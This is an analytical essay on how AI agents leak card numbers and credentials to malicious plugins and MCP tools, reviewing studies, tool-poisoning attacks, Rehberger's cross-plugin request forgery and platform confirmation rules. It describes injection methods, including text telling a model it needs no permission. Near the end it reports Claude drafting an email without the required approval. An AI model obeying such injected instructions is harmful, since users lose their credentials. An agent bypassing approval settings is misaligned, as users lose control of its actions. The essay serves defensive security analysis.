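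A small risk also grows with repeated requests. With *P* = 0.08, the chance that the operator gets the card number at least once in ten bookings is 1 − 0.92<sup>10</sup>, or about 57%. This assumes the bookings are independent. A model that has chosen the legitimate plugin once may keep choosing it, which would make the real figure lower.

### Agents that hand over card and login data

Researchers have directly tested whether agents give card details and passwords to the wrong recipient, but mostly with websites. A web form is similar to a plugin's schema in that a stranger chooses the fields and the agent fills them in.

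In February 2025, Li and colleagues built a website for an invented refrigerator with a form that asked for card details. They put a card number and an address in the instructions of Anthropic's Computer Use agent, and published posts on Reddit that told agents to visit the site. The agent gave away the private data in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none of the 10 trials when the researchers gave it the link directly. They conclude that the agent trusted the site because the link came from a well-known platform. Ten trials with one post are a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. They had also attacked MultiOn successfully, but the product went offline before they could measure a success rate.

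This experiment is old, and its pages contained instructions aimed at the agent. Two newer studies used current models and the kinds of deception people face.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a store of invented account data and exposed them to phishing pages, which imitate a real service to collect logins. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Each phishing page had a warning sign, such as a misspelled domain name or an unencrypted connection. In one part, the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in. In another, the user only asked the agent to sort an inbox that contained a phishing message. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent submitted account data to a phishing page.

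Every model leaked data in both parts, so some agents entered credentials when nobody had asked them to log in. According to *LoginTrap* (2026), an agent has to judge whether the task requires logging in before the question of how to protect a password arises.

The models leaked less while sorting the inbox, but they completed fewer of the genuine tasks. Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether an agent could avoid a phishing link and still deal with the real bill or account problem through the proper site. Success rates ranged from 0% to 27.7%. An agent that withholds a password may leave its user with an unpaid bill, and the user may respond by giving it looser instructions.

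Giving agents a list of the services' genuine domains and telling them to check it made most models leak less and complete more genuine logins when the user had asked for one. A model calling a plugin has less to check than a web agent, because the web agent can see the address of the page it is on, while the model sees a name and a description that the operator wrote.

In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from real reports, including fake shops and investment schemes, and added warning signs that an agent could see before it paid or submitted data. They tested six models on these sites and on 53 legitimate ones. The models completed the harmful action on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. They were more likely to make payments than to give away credentials or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

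The models could often recognise the fraud. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell for 35% of the scams while carrying out a task, but identified 98% of the sites as scams when the researchers only asked it to assess them. Some agents noted suspicious terms and continued anyway, apparently because they took the user's request as permission. The traveller's agent could similarly reason that because she asked for a flight and the plugin requests a card number, she must have agreed to send it. A one-sentence warning made the agents less likely to fall for scams but also less likely to finish tasks on legitimate sites.

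These studies make the inference from ContextLeak more credible, because they show that agents with current models release credentials to recipients who should not have them. Wu and colleagues observed greater caution with credentials, which is a reason to expect passwords to leak less often than ordinary conversation. This caution may protect a card number less during a booking, since the agent is using the card to pay for the traveller.

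### MCPTox and the confused deputy

A malicious plugin can also cause harm without being called. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) tested tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a plugin's description to make the model misuse other, legitimate tools. One such instruction was to read the user's private SSH key before any file operation.

The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each with an ordinary request and a poisoned description. They counted an attack as successful if the model called an honest tool to carry out the hidden instruction. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. The attacks worked best when they changed one value in a call the user wanted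 anyway, such as the recipient of an email, and these succeeded 46.7% of the time.

Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. The attacks succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 14.0% of cases when it answered immediately and in 41.8% when it reasoned first. All these models are at least a year old, so the figures are useful as history and for comparing kinds of attack, but they do not show how current agents would perform.

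The measure of success also differs from credential theft. When a poisoned description leads a model to read a private key, the key enters the context but has not yet left the computer. The attacker needs another call to get it out. Conversely, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as failed when the model called the poisoned tool itself, because this was less stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, but they would have served a malicious operator who wanted data in the arguments.

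MCPTox describes a problem close to the "confused deputy", which the computer scientist Norm Hardy named in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. A user told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler destroyed the billing records, which the user had no right to change.

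An agent that reads a private key or redirects an email because of a poisoned description acts as a confused deputy, using its own permission to read files and send messages on the attacker's behalf. An agent that writes a card number into a call to a malicious plugin gives that number to the plugin's operator. The owner can stop a confused deputy by shutting down the agent or revoking its permissions, but the operator can still use the card number until the bank blocks the card.

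### Other ways to lose a credential

Several other attacks end with a stolen or misused credential, and they call for different defences.

| Route | Who or what the attacker misleads | How the attacker benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious plugin receives an argument | The model | The model writes the credential into a call to the plugin |
| Phishing of the user | The user | She types the credential into a false page |
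| Malware | The user, when she installs the program | The program reads a file and sends it without the model |
| Injected content and an honest plugin | The model | The model follows instructions in a web page or message and sends the data out |
| Confused deputy | The program with authority | The program uses its authority for the attacker, who never holds the credential |

Iqbal and colleagues note that a malicious plugin could phish the user by sending her to a login page that imitates another service. Keeping credentials out of the model's context would not help, because she would enter her password on the page herself. A local plugin can also contain malware.

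Injected content is the route most easily mistaken for a malicious plugin. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes the attack in three stages. First, a legitimate plugin fetches outside content in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The model then follows those instructions and collects private data with its other tools. Finally, the model writes the data into a tool call that sends it to the attacker's server. This last stage looks just like a call to a malicious plugin, but every plugin the user installed may be legitimate, so a store that vetted its developers perfectly would not prevent the attack. The Reddit experiment belongs mainly to this type, since the instructions came from posts and a website.

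### A plugin that really needs a key

A rule that plugins should not ask for credentials is hard to apply to server management. Suppose a developer asks her agent to restart a web server through a plugin that works like ChatSSHPlug. In this design, the plugin can only log in with her private key. She tells the agent to send the key, and it does. The model has interpreted everything correctly, and the plugin's field for the key is relevant to the task.

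An honest plugin and a malicious one would make the same request here. They differ in what the operator does afterwards, which neither the developer nor the model can observe. Under the definition used so far, the plugin is malicious only if its operator uses the key against the developer. But she is exposed as soon as the key reaches the operator's server. If an honest operator later sells the business or is hacked, the new holder of the key can use it without another tool call.

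Many plugins need credentials. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% required credentials. Just over half relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Banning plugins that need credentials would remove most of the servers in that sample. Users often put the key in a configuration file, where the plugin can read it without going through the model. This keeps the key out of the context and away from other plugins, but does not protect against the plugin the key is for.

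AutoInfra1's design is somewhat safer than ChatSSHPlug's, although Iqbal and colleagues list both under the same risk. The developer adds the plugin's public key to her server and keeps her own private key secret. She can later delete the plugin's key from the server, which blocks its future logins without affecting hers. Until she does, the plugin's operator may have as much control over the server as she has, and can use it to add another key without her knowledge. A narrower permission, such as the right to restart one service for the next hour, would let the plugin do its job with much less power. OAuth offers this kind of limited access for many online accounts.

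## What REST interfaces and plugin platforms do and do not restrict

Once a flight plugin has the traveller's card number, little can restrain its operator except the terms on which it received the number. Software can check the terms in the plugin's API specification, but people have to enforce those in the platform's rules.

### What an API specification fixes

Developers of ChatGPT plugins and GPT Actions describe their services in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying web interfaces. An OpenAPI file sets the server's address, the path and HTTP method of each operation, and the names and types of the fields. Software can check a request against all of these. If a model sent a list of airports for Kayak's `origin` field, which takes a string, a program could reject the request without any information about flights.

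The malicious flight plugin might publish an entry like this one:

```yaml
paths:
  /book:
    post:
      summary: Book a flight
      requestBody:
        content:
          application/json:
            schema:
              properties:
                route:
                  type: string
                card_number:
                  type: string
                  description: Card used to pay for the ticket
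```

An honest airline could publish the same lines. The type specifies that the card number is text. The description gives a purpose, but no program compares it with what the server later does. The format has no standard field for how long the operator keeps the number or which other companies receive it. OpenAPI lets developers add fields whose names begin with `x-`, so a platform could require a retention period. The operator would still fill it in, and software could check only that the entry was there.

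| What the traveller may want to know | Where she can find it | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Which server receives the card number | API specification | The platform's software |
| Whether the plugin expects a card number | Schema | The platform's software |
| Why the plugin needs it | Field description, privacy policy | A reviewer, if the plugin is in a store that reviews plugins |
| How long the operator keeps it | Privacy policy | Usually nobody outside the company |
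| Who else receives it | Privacy policy | Usually nobody outside the company |

A 2023 plugin's manifest linked to its legal information, next to the descriptions. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, the current rules for its directory, require every plugin to have a privacy policy that covers purposes, recipients and retention periods, and users can read it before they install the plugin. Users and regulators can hold the company to such a policy, but the policy does not block requests and may be wrong. According to its policy, PDF Exporter did not collect personal information, yet the plugin received credentials from a chat.

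### A phone's camera and a remote server

On a phone, the operating system controls the camera, so an app can't take a picture without the user's permission, regardless of how the app is described. Iqbal and colleagues recommend that platforms for language models use a similar permission model to regulate access to data and system resources.

*Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024) compares ChatGPT plugins with Chrome and Firefox extensions. Extension developers upload their complete code, and the browser runs it on the user's machine. The user confirms an extension's permissions before installing it and can adjust them later. A ChatGPT plugin runs on its developer's server, so the developer can update it more easily, but the user cannot inspect its code. Chrome also runs each extension in a sandbox, which limits its access to user data and other extensions. In the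 version of ChatGPT that Iqbal and colleagues tested, all plugins worked within the same conversation, so one plugin could receive what the user had told another.

A phone's operating system controls an app's access to data but has little control over how the app uses that data later. Once the user has allowed an app to use the camera, the app can send her photos to its maker's server, over which the phone has no more influence than ChatGPT has over a plugin's server. The operating system's advantage is that it can ask the user before releasing data, and the app cannot get the data without it.

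The platform could do the same for a remote plugin, because every tool call passes through the platform's software. It could hold back the card number until the traveller agrees to send it to that company. OpenAI has built a related feature for its business customers. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes "parameter constraints", which let an administrator set rules for the values a model may write into a tool call. For example, an administrator can restrict the recipient field of an email tool to addresses at the company's own domain. The model can read the rule before it writes the call, and the restriction holds even if a prompt injection specifies another recipient.

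These constraints limit what leaves the conversation, and they do not depend on the plugin's author. They work best where someone knows in advance which values are acceptable. An administrator can list her company's domains, but the traveller can't predict every travel agency she may want to pay. The feature is also for enterprise administrators, so the traveller could not use it from a personal account.

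Iqbal and colleagues also suggest that platforms host the plugins' source code, as app stores do, and review it at each update. Reviewers might then find a line that copies card numbers to a file. But a flight booking request eventually has to reach an airline or a payment company, whose servers the reviewers could not inspect.

### GET, POST and the "consequential" flag

In 2023, OpenAI required plugin developers to build a confirmation step for requests that might alter the user's data, such as POST requests. This rule relies on the web convention that a GET request should change nothing on the server, while a POST request may. The convention concerns effects on the server and does not limit what the client sends.

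The malicious flight plugin could therefore collect the card number during a fare search:

`GET /fares?from=LIS&to=OSL&card=4111111111111111`

A plugin's author could have a GET search ask for a card number and explain in the schema that some cards come with discounts. The search changes no booking and charges no money, but it gives the operator the card number. GET may even be worse than POST for sending a secret, because web servers commonly log the addresses of incoming requests. Conversely, Kayak's flight search uses POST although looking up flights alters nothing, so a rule based on the method would interrupt the user for a harmless request.

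For GPT Actions, OpenAI made the rule more flexible with a flag called `x-openai-isConsequential`. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, the action's author sets the flag in the OpenAPI file:

- If the value is `true`, ChatGPT must ask the user before every call and does not offer an "always allow" button.
- If the value is `false`, ChatGPT offers the button.
- If the author leaves the flag out, ChatGPT treats GET requests as `false` and all others as `true`.

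The table applies these rules to four requests.

| Request | Method | Alters anything | Sends the card number | Flag | What ChatGPT does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight search like Kayak's | POST | No | No | Absent | Asks every time |
| Fare search with a card field | GET | No | Yes | Absent | Offers "always allow" |
| Booking | POST | Yes | Yes | Absent | Asks every time |
| Booking | POST | Yes | Yes | `false` | Offers "always allow" |

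A traveller who uses the fare search may still see a prompt the first time. If she chooses "always allow", later searches can send her card number without another prompt. In the last row, the operator has removed the stricter treatment by changing one word in its own file. OpenAI gives booking and paying for a hotel room as an example of a consequential action, so this operator would be misusing the flag, but the value the author enters overrides the default.

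Honest developers also want fewer interruptions. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, a builder reports that setting the flag to `false` on a POST request worked. Another participant calls this a great help for building custom GPTs.

Microsoft uses the same flag for API plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot. By default, Copilot shows the user the data it is about to send and lets her refuse. The prompt normally offers "always allow" for GET but not for POST, PATCH, PUT or DELETE, which usually change something. A developer can set the flag to `false` for an operation, which turns off the prompt after the first time. Developers can also rewrite the prompt's text. Microsoft advises them to set the flag to `true` for any action with side effects in the external system. This advice would not obviously cover a fare search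 that collects card numbers, since the harm comes from what the recipient learns.

### MCP and the case against REST

REST methods were never meant to signal danger to a person's data, but replacing REST would not necessarily solve these problems. MCP instead uses JSON-RPC, a message format in which a program names a procedure and supplies its parameters. A flight search and a payment are both sent as `tools/call`, so a platform has no separate methods on which to base its confirmation rule.

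A Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool's `inputSchema` gives the names and types of its input fields, much as OpenAPI does. The current MCP specification also allows an `outputSchema`, which lets the client check the form of the answer. Neither schema has a standard entry for how long the tool's operator keeps an argument or who else receives it.

MCP replaced the signal from HTTP methods with annotations, which the server's author attaches to each tool. In a blog post about them, Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four yes-or-no hints:

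| Hint | What it tells the client | Value if absent |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | Yes |

The defaults are the worst-case values, so an author gains nothing by omitting the annotations if the client follows the defaults. Clients vary in how strictly they do so. A more important limitation for credentials is that none of the hints covers what the tool receives. A fare search that collects card numbers could carry `readOnlyHint: true` and appear correctly labeled, and a client that accepted the label might skip the confirmation step.

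The designers of MCP knew that plugin authors could lie in their annotations. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The designers settled on calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, most clients take installation itself as the sign of trust, so a malicious plugin would gain that status as soon as the user installs it. At the time, no MCP client showed the annotations in its approval prompts, so users could not compare the author's label with the request they were asked to approve.

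Five proposals for further annotations were open at that time, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. They were partly a response to what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send messages out. Labels for these abilities could help a client detect when a conversation combines all three. They would help most against injected instructions that misuse legitimate plugins, because a malicious operator could label its own plugin falsely. The blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out.

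So REST is only slightly to blame. Platforms extended one of its conventions into a safety rule, but MCP has no such convention and restrains the recipient no better. Both interfaces check only the form of a request, and any other format would have the same limit unless something outside the operator's control enforced its terms.

### OpenAI's rules in 2023

The interface did not restrict plugin operators, so OpenAI had to do so through its rules. Iqbal and colleagues list OpenAI's 2023 requirements, several of which protected users' data. The last column of the table follows from the plugins' design, in which each developer ran its own server.

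| Rule | What it prevented | What an operator could still do |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS for all traffic | Outsiders reading data on the way | Read and keep the data on arrival |
| Communication only with the plugin's root domain, its main web domain | Calls that went straight to another domain | Forward the data from its own server |
| Review before listing | Openly harmful descriptions or fields | Handle the data differently from what it told the reviewers |
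| Removal of plugins that changed | Unreviewed changes, if OpenAI noticed them | Change code on its server that OpenAI could not see |
| User identifiers that lasted no longer than a day or a chat session | Following a user over time through OpenAI's identifier | Recognise her by her login, email address or card number |

OpenAI also required authentication for plugins that took actions on the user's behalf. Other rules covered content, branding and image generation, and had little to do with credentials.

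Iqbal and colleagues called the restrictions a step in the right direction but insufficient to secure the platform. They also cited anecdotal evidence and some developers' experience suggesting that OpenAI had not fully enforced the restrictions. When the researchers told plugin makers about their findings, they learned that at least one had already reported its problem to OpenAI. Only OpenAI could fix the problem, and it had not done so.

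OpenAI told the researchers that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. This reply is easier to understand if "platform" means OpenAI's own systems, since a plugin operator who copies a user's private key does no damage to ChatGPT. But defining risk that way leaves out the user, so it doesn't answer the researchers' objection. The user had nobody except the platform to turn to before the harm occurred, because the platform chose which plugins to list, carried the requests and hid their contents from the user by default.

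### The rules in force for ChatGPT

OpenAI's current rules deal with credentials much more directly. They ban plugins from collecting card data, passwords and API keys, and require each input field to relate to the tool's stated purpose. OpenAI's terms for app developers separately forbid apps to process payment card data. Plugins may not request the full conversation "just in case", and their descriptions may not seek secrets or steer the model away from competitors. These rules would prohibit ChatSSHPlug's request for a private key and Expedia's instruction to use its plugin for all travel questions.

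Developers must also verify their identity and their affiliation with any business they publish for. This makes a thief easier to find and a copy of another company's plugin harder to list, but it does not reveal what a company does with a card number. It offers less protection if an attacker breaks into the servers of a company that OpenAI has verified.

OpenAI requires developers to explicitly set three of the MCP annotation hints for every tool, and an automated review checks them. It no longer asks for a written justification, though developers can appeal if the review finds a problem. OpenAI's guidelines classify irreversible transactions as destructive and warn that annotations do not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations. They also forbid generic tools that hide many operations behind one entry, so that reviewers can examine each operation separately.

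Reviewers can easily spot a field called `card_number`. A field for "special requests" is harder to judge, because a hotel or airline may need one, but the model could write a card number into it. For plugins that need a login, developers give OpenAI a demo account with sample data. Reviewers can use it to test the service, but it doesn't give them access to the service's records. An operator could pass every test and then start keeping data it had promised to delete.

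A business can connect ChatGPT to custom MCP apps, which the directory's rules do not cover and OpenAI does not vet. In its white paper, OpenAI warns that malicious servers may try to extract information, and tells organisations to treat any data they send to a custom app's server as shared externally. In business and enterprise workspaces, only an owner or administrator can add a custom app. OpenAI also screens prompts and tool calls, requires the user to confirm write operations and blocks domains it knows to be malicious, though domain blocking does little against an operator that nobody has reported yet.

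An app can also gain new abilities after it is approved. When an administrator enables all of an app's read and write actions, ChatGPT also turns on a setting that enables any actions the developer adds later. The administrator can change this setting so that new actions require manual review. ChatGPT's controls for custom MCP connections do not directly govern Codex when used from the command line or a code editor, so a company has to manage the two separately.

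Users have settings of their own. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, though not every account offers all of them:

- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads app information or makes a change.
- "Allow read actions" requires approval only for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" approves low-risk actions automatically, while ChatGPT may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
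- "Allow all actions" removes the additional prompts for supported actions.

The second level has the same weakness as the rule about GET and POST, since it depends on whether an action changes something. The third is more promising for credentials, because OpenAI's examples of actions that may need additional review include sharing sensitive financial or identity information, whether or not this alters a record. A fare search carrying a card number could therefore trigger a prompt, if ChatGPT detects the number and takes the recipient into account. This is a better criterion than the HTTP method, but it makes the user depend on ChatGPT's assessment of each request.

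### What MCP requires and recommends

In the MCP specification, the capitalized words "MUST" and "SHOULD" mark, respectively, a requirement and a recommendation that a developer can depart from for good reason.

The current Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. These requirements protect the server from bad requests and the client from bad responses, but they do not restrict what the server's operator does with a valid card number.

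The rules that would help the traveller most are recommendations to the client. The client should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. It should also show the user the inputs before it calls the server, to prevent malicious or accidental leaks. If her client did both, she would see her card number and the tool about to receive it. A client that sends the number without showing it to her can still work with every MCP server.

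The general principles in the previous edition contained a stricter rule, which required the application to obtain explicit consent before exposing user data to a server (Model Context Protocol, 2025). However, the example messages for a tool call do not show whether anyone gave that consent. The server receives the same function name and arguments whether or not the traveller read the request.

A user's consent to a tool can also go out of date. *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP clients do not ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. A remote server can change its description at any time, or on a timer. A plugin installed as a package on the user's computer usually needs an update before its description can change, which gives the user or their software a chance to inspect the new version.

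An MCP server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, but a malicious operator could leave the notification out. A client could instead save the descriptions the user approved and compare them with the current ones. This would catch a new instruction to read private keys, but not an operator who keeps the description the same and starts storing card numbers on the server.

### Malicious plugins in use

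In February 2026, The Hacker News reported on a malicious copy of an MCP server that connects AI assistants to health data from the Oura Ring. The attackers had created at least five fake GitHub accounts with copies of the original project. They put the malicious version under another account and listed the fake accounts as contributors, leaving out the original author. They then submitted it to MCP Market, a public directory, where it appeared among harmless alternatives and was still listed at the time of the report.

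Launching the server from its ZIP archive ran a hidden script that installed SmartLoader. SmartLoader then installed StealC, malware that steals credentials, browser passwords and data from cryptocurrency wallets. The malware did not need a model to select a tool or write a password into an argument, so a stricter schema or an accurate annotation would not have prevented the theft.

The case therefore reveals little about the model's part in the argument, but it does show that a directory listing can be weak evidence that a server is safe. Straiker, the security company that discovered the campaign, says the attackers spent months building a credible history. It recommends that organisations verify where a server comes from, review it before installation and watch for suspicious outgoing traffic. Checking the server's origin might have exposed the missing original author. A sandbox could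 also have kept the malware away from the user's other files.

In the case of postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, the model did pass the data to the plugin. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that the package's developer, after releasing a series of harmless versions, had added a line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The agent supplied the text and recipient the user wanted as arguments, and the package added another recipient without reporting this to the agent. The attacker would obtain a credential only if an email contained one, such as a temporary password.

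The traveller's booking is more like the postmark-mcp case than the Oura case. The traveller and the postmark-mcp user both want the plugin to have their information for one purpose, but the operator also uses it for another. The change to postmark-mcp required no new field or description, and a user who approved each email would have seen only the recipient she expected.

A directory that receives a plugin's code can scan it for such behaviour. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested existing scanners, including the widely used malware service VirusTotal, general programs for finding security flaws in code, and scanners that Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group had made for agent tools. The test set contained malicious tools, some of which hid harmful code inside a working product, and real tools that served as harmless examples. The scanners missed many of the malicious tools and wrongly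 flagged many of the harmless ones.

Both kinds of error matter to a large directory such as mcp.so, which reached more than 20,000 tools in about a year. If a scanner often flags harmless tools, the directory's staff have to check many warnings by hand or start ignoring them. The test does not measure how common malicious tools are, because the researchers produced the malicious examples themselves. They cite separate work by Liu and colleagues (2026) for measurements of malicious tools in actual use.

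Scanning is least useful for a remote plugin, which cannot open the traveller's files and gets her card number only from the model. Hu and colleagues note that scanners have no source code to analyse when the developer offers only a remote service. A tester could send the service a booking and examine the reply, but the server could return the same ticket whether or not it kept a copy of the card number.

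### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026 a public disagreement arose over how far a user's permission can excuse an unsafe design. MCP clients can start a local server by running a command on the computer, then exchange messages with it through standard input and output (STDIO). ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security researchers found a way to abuse this feature in GPT Researcher, which lets users configure an MCP server by supplying the command and its arguments.

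GPT Researcher ran any command the researchers entered, even if the command did not start an MCP server. It returned an error only after running the command. The researchers first suspected an adapter made by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. OX Security says it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers. An attacker who could do this might reach the databases, chat histories and API keys on those servers.

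LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic did not consider it a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters and to state that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security replied that it was unreasonable to expect tens of thousands of developers each to find and fix a weakness in an official software kit they trusted. As a security vendor, OX Security benefits from attention to such flaws, but the dispute was over who should prevent the behaviour, not whether it occurred.

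Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer who adds a server to her own computer, because the feature exists to start programs and she chose which one to start. The position is less convincing when a company runs a service like GPT Researcher for other people. A stranger can then supply the command while the company bears the damage, and the stranger's permission does not mean the company agreed.

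Even on her own computer, the developer may approve a change to a file without realizing that the command in it can open anything her account can, including her private keys. Someone who installed the false Oura server could have given the same permission while believing she was connecting her agent to a health tracker.

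## Confirmation steps: what they protect and how they are lost

A confirmation step makes an action wait until a person approves or refuses it. When the traveller's agent asks whether it may use a flight plugin, this step is her last chance to keep her card number from the malicious plugin's operator. But her approval isn't real permission if she doesn't know what the plugin can access. The same is true of a developer who approves a command without knowing that it can open her private keys.

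### What a prompt has to show

To protect a credential, a confirmation step has to name the recipient, the data and what will happen if the person agrees. It has to come before the data is sent, and the person has to be able to refuse. The first prompt in the table would meet these conditions for the traveller, but the others, which are common kinds of prompt, do not.

| Prompt | Recipient | Data | Effect | Before the data leaves | Refusal possible |
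|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send card number ending 1111 to cheapfares.example to pay €180?" | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the plugin's author describes it | Yes | Yes |
| "Allow this plugin?" | Only a name the author chose | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Always allow", from the second call on | No | No | No | No prompt appears | Only through the settings |
| "Run `cargo build`?" | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

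The question "Allow this plugin?" usually appears when the user installs or first uses a plugin. The traveller can refuse, but she has little to go on except the plugin's name. She may answer months before she types a card number into a chat, and the question gives no sign that the plugin will ever ask for one.

The first prompt may be good, but if the traveller chooses "always allow", her answer also covers later calls containing data she never agreed to send, as with the fare search that collects card numbers.

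A confirmation prompt can also show a command without showing its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, the standard command for compiling a Rust program. If the project depends on a malicious package, that package's build script can read the user's SSH key and change their shell settings. Reading the prompt carefully does not reveal this, because the prompt does not mention the build script.

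Even for the first prompt in the table, the stated effect is only a claim by the plugin's author, which the agent's software cannot check. A protective confirmation keeps data from leaving without the traveller's knowledge, but it cannot help her if she knowingly sends the data to a dishonest company.

A local plugin can generally read the user's files without any tool call, so the confirmation prompt would have to appear before the plugin starts or when it tries to open a file.

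### Booking a flight by hand and through an agent

When the traveller books a flight by hand, she hardly needs a separate confirmation step, because each stage requires her to act. She searches for fares, opens a site and can check that its address belongs to the company she expects. Her password manager may help, since it normally offers a saved login only at the address where she saved it. She then enters her card number in a field she can see, reads the total and presses a button.

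| Decision | By hand | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which site to use | She compares results and opens one | The model picks a plugin by its description |
| Whether the site is genuine | She looks at the address and the pages | The model relies on a name and description that the operator wrote |
| What to type | She fills in each field and can leave one blank or stop | The model fills in the arguments from its context |
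| Whether to pay | She reads the total and presses the button | The model sends the call, with or without a prompt |

By hand, the traveller has several chances to stop, with the address and the price in front of her, while an agent may prompt her once or not at all. She can still make a mistake at any of these points. Phishing works because people misjudge addresses, and the operator of a malicious plugin could also build a malicious website. An agent may even do better at some of the checks. Most models in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues leaked fewer logins once they had a list of genuine domains to consult.

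One good confirmation prompt can return some of these decisions to her. She can easily judge whether she wants to send a card number and spend €180. The choice of site is harder to return, because she has not seen the alternatives or visited the company's pages, and she may not recognize its name or address.

### When one plugin's output triggers another

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an agent could call a plugin without the user asking for it. He had ChatGPT open a web page through a browsing plugin. The page contained an instruction to look for flights, and ChatGPT called Expedia's plugin without any further action from him. Rehberger calls this "Cross Plugin Request Forgery" in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog, Embrace the Red. The name comes from cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes a visitor's browser send a request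 she did not intend, such as one that changes her router's settings.

An unwanted flight search does little harm, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more access. Zapier's plugin could read a user's email through an OAuth login. He put instructions on a web page. When ChatGPT opened the page, it fetched the latest email through Zapier, summarised it, and used the browsing plugin to send the summary to an outside address. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (19 May 2023), Willison called this the first working example he had seen of an attack that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

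The plugins were all legitimate, and an attacker would not need to own the page, only to get text onto it.

ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation on its own, so Rehberger's text also told the model that it did not need permission. If the model decides whether to ask, the text that starts an attack can also stop it from asking. Zapier responded by requiring an authenticated confirmation. Rehberger considers the authentication essential, because an attacker could otherwise have ChatGPT open the confirmation link itself. The definition above therefore works only if a person answers the request and the model cannot answer for her.

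In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins, 51 of which used OAuth. He sampled a few and found more that were vulnerable to the same attack. One was Chat with Code, which worked with a user's GitHub account. In his demonstration, a web page made ChatGPT switch private code repositories to public.

The same plugin also caused trouble without an attacker. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue (a public post about a project), apparently by accident. After the report drew attention, OpenAI removed the plugin for breaking its rule that plugins must ask for confirmation. Rehberger noted that other plugins remained vulnerable. He also pointed out that reading data is as exposed to attack as writing it, since the model can pass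 on whatever it reads. A confirmation prompt that appears only before changes would not have appeared when ChatGPT fetched the email through Zapier.

### How five agents asked for permission in 2026

Three years later, Michael and Roesner tested how commercial agents ask users for permission. In late May and early June 2026, they examined Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They set up each agent with a new account and gave it limited access, such as to a local folder or a Gmail account made for the test. They then asked it to do tasks that needed this access, repeated the tasks under each available setting, and tried to revoke the permission.

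ChatGPT's chat mode asked the user to confirm every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. OpenAI's help page on app permissions now describes settings that remove many of these prompts, so either the product has changed or the test account lacked those settings. Codex also asked for confirmation by default. Users could switch its optional automated reviewer on or off only for all the tools in a session at once.

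In ChatGPT's agent mode, the model operates a remote browser. Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for that browser and no way for users to approve or refuse the agent's actions in it. The agent opened Gmail without asking permission, although chat mode required permission for the same access. If the traveller had booked her flight this way in June 2026, she could not have set a rule requiring the agent to ask before it entered her card number.

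Claude offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed the call to the email tool labelled as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but a user who had chosen "Needs approval" would reasonably have expected a prompt. Users could rule out such silent approvals only by blocking the tool.

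Refusing or withdrawing permission could also be difficult. Claude Cowork kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. A new session started without that access, but reopening the old one restored it.

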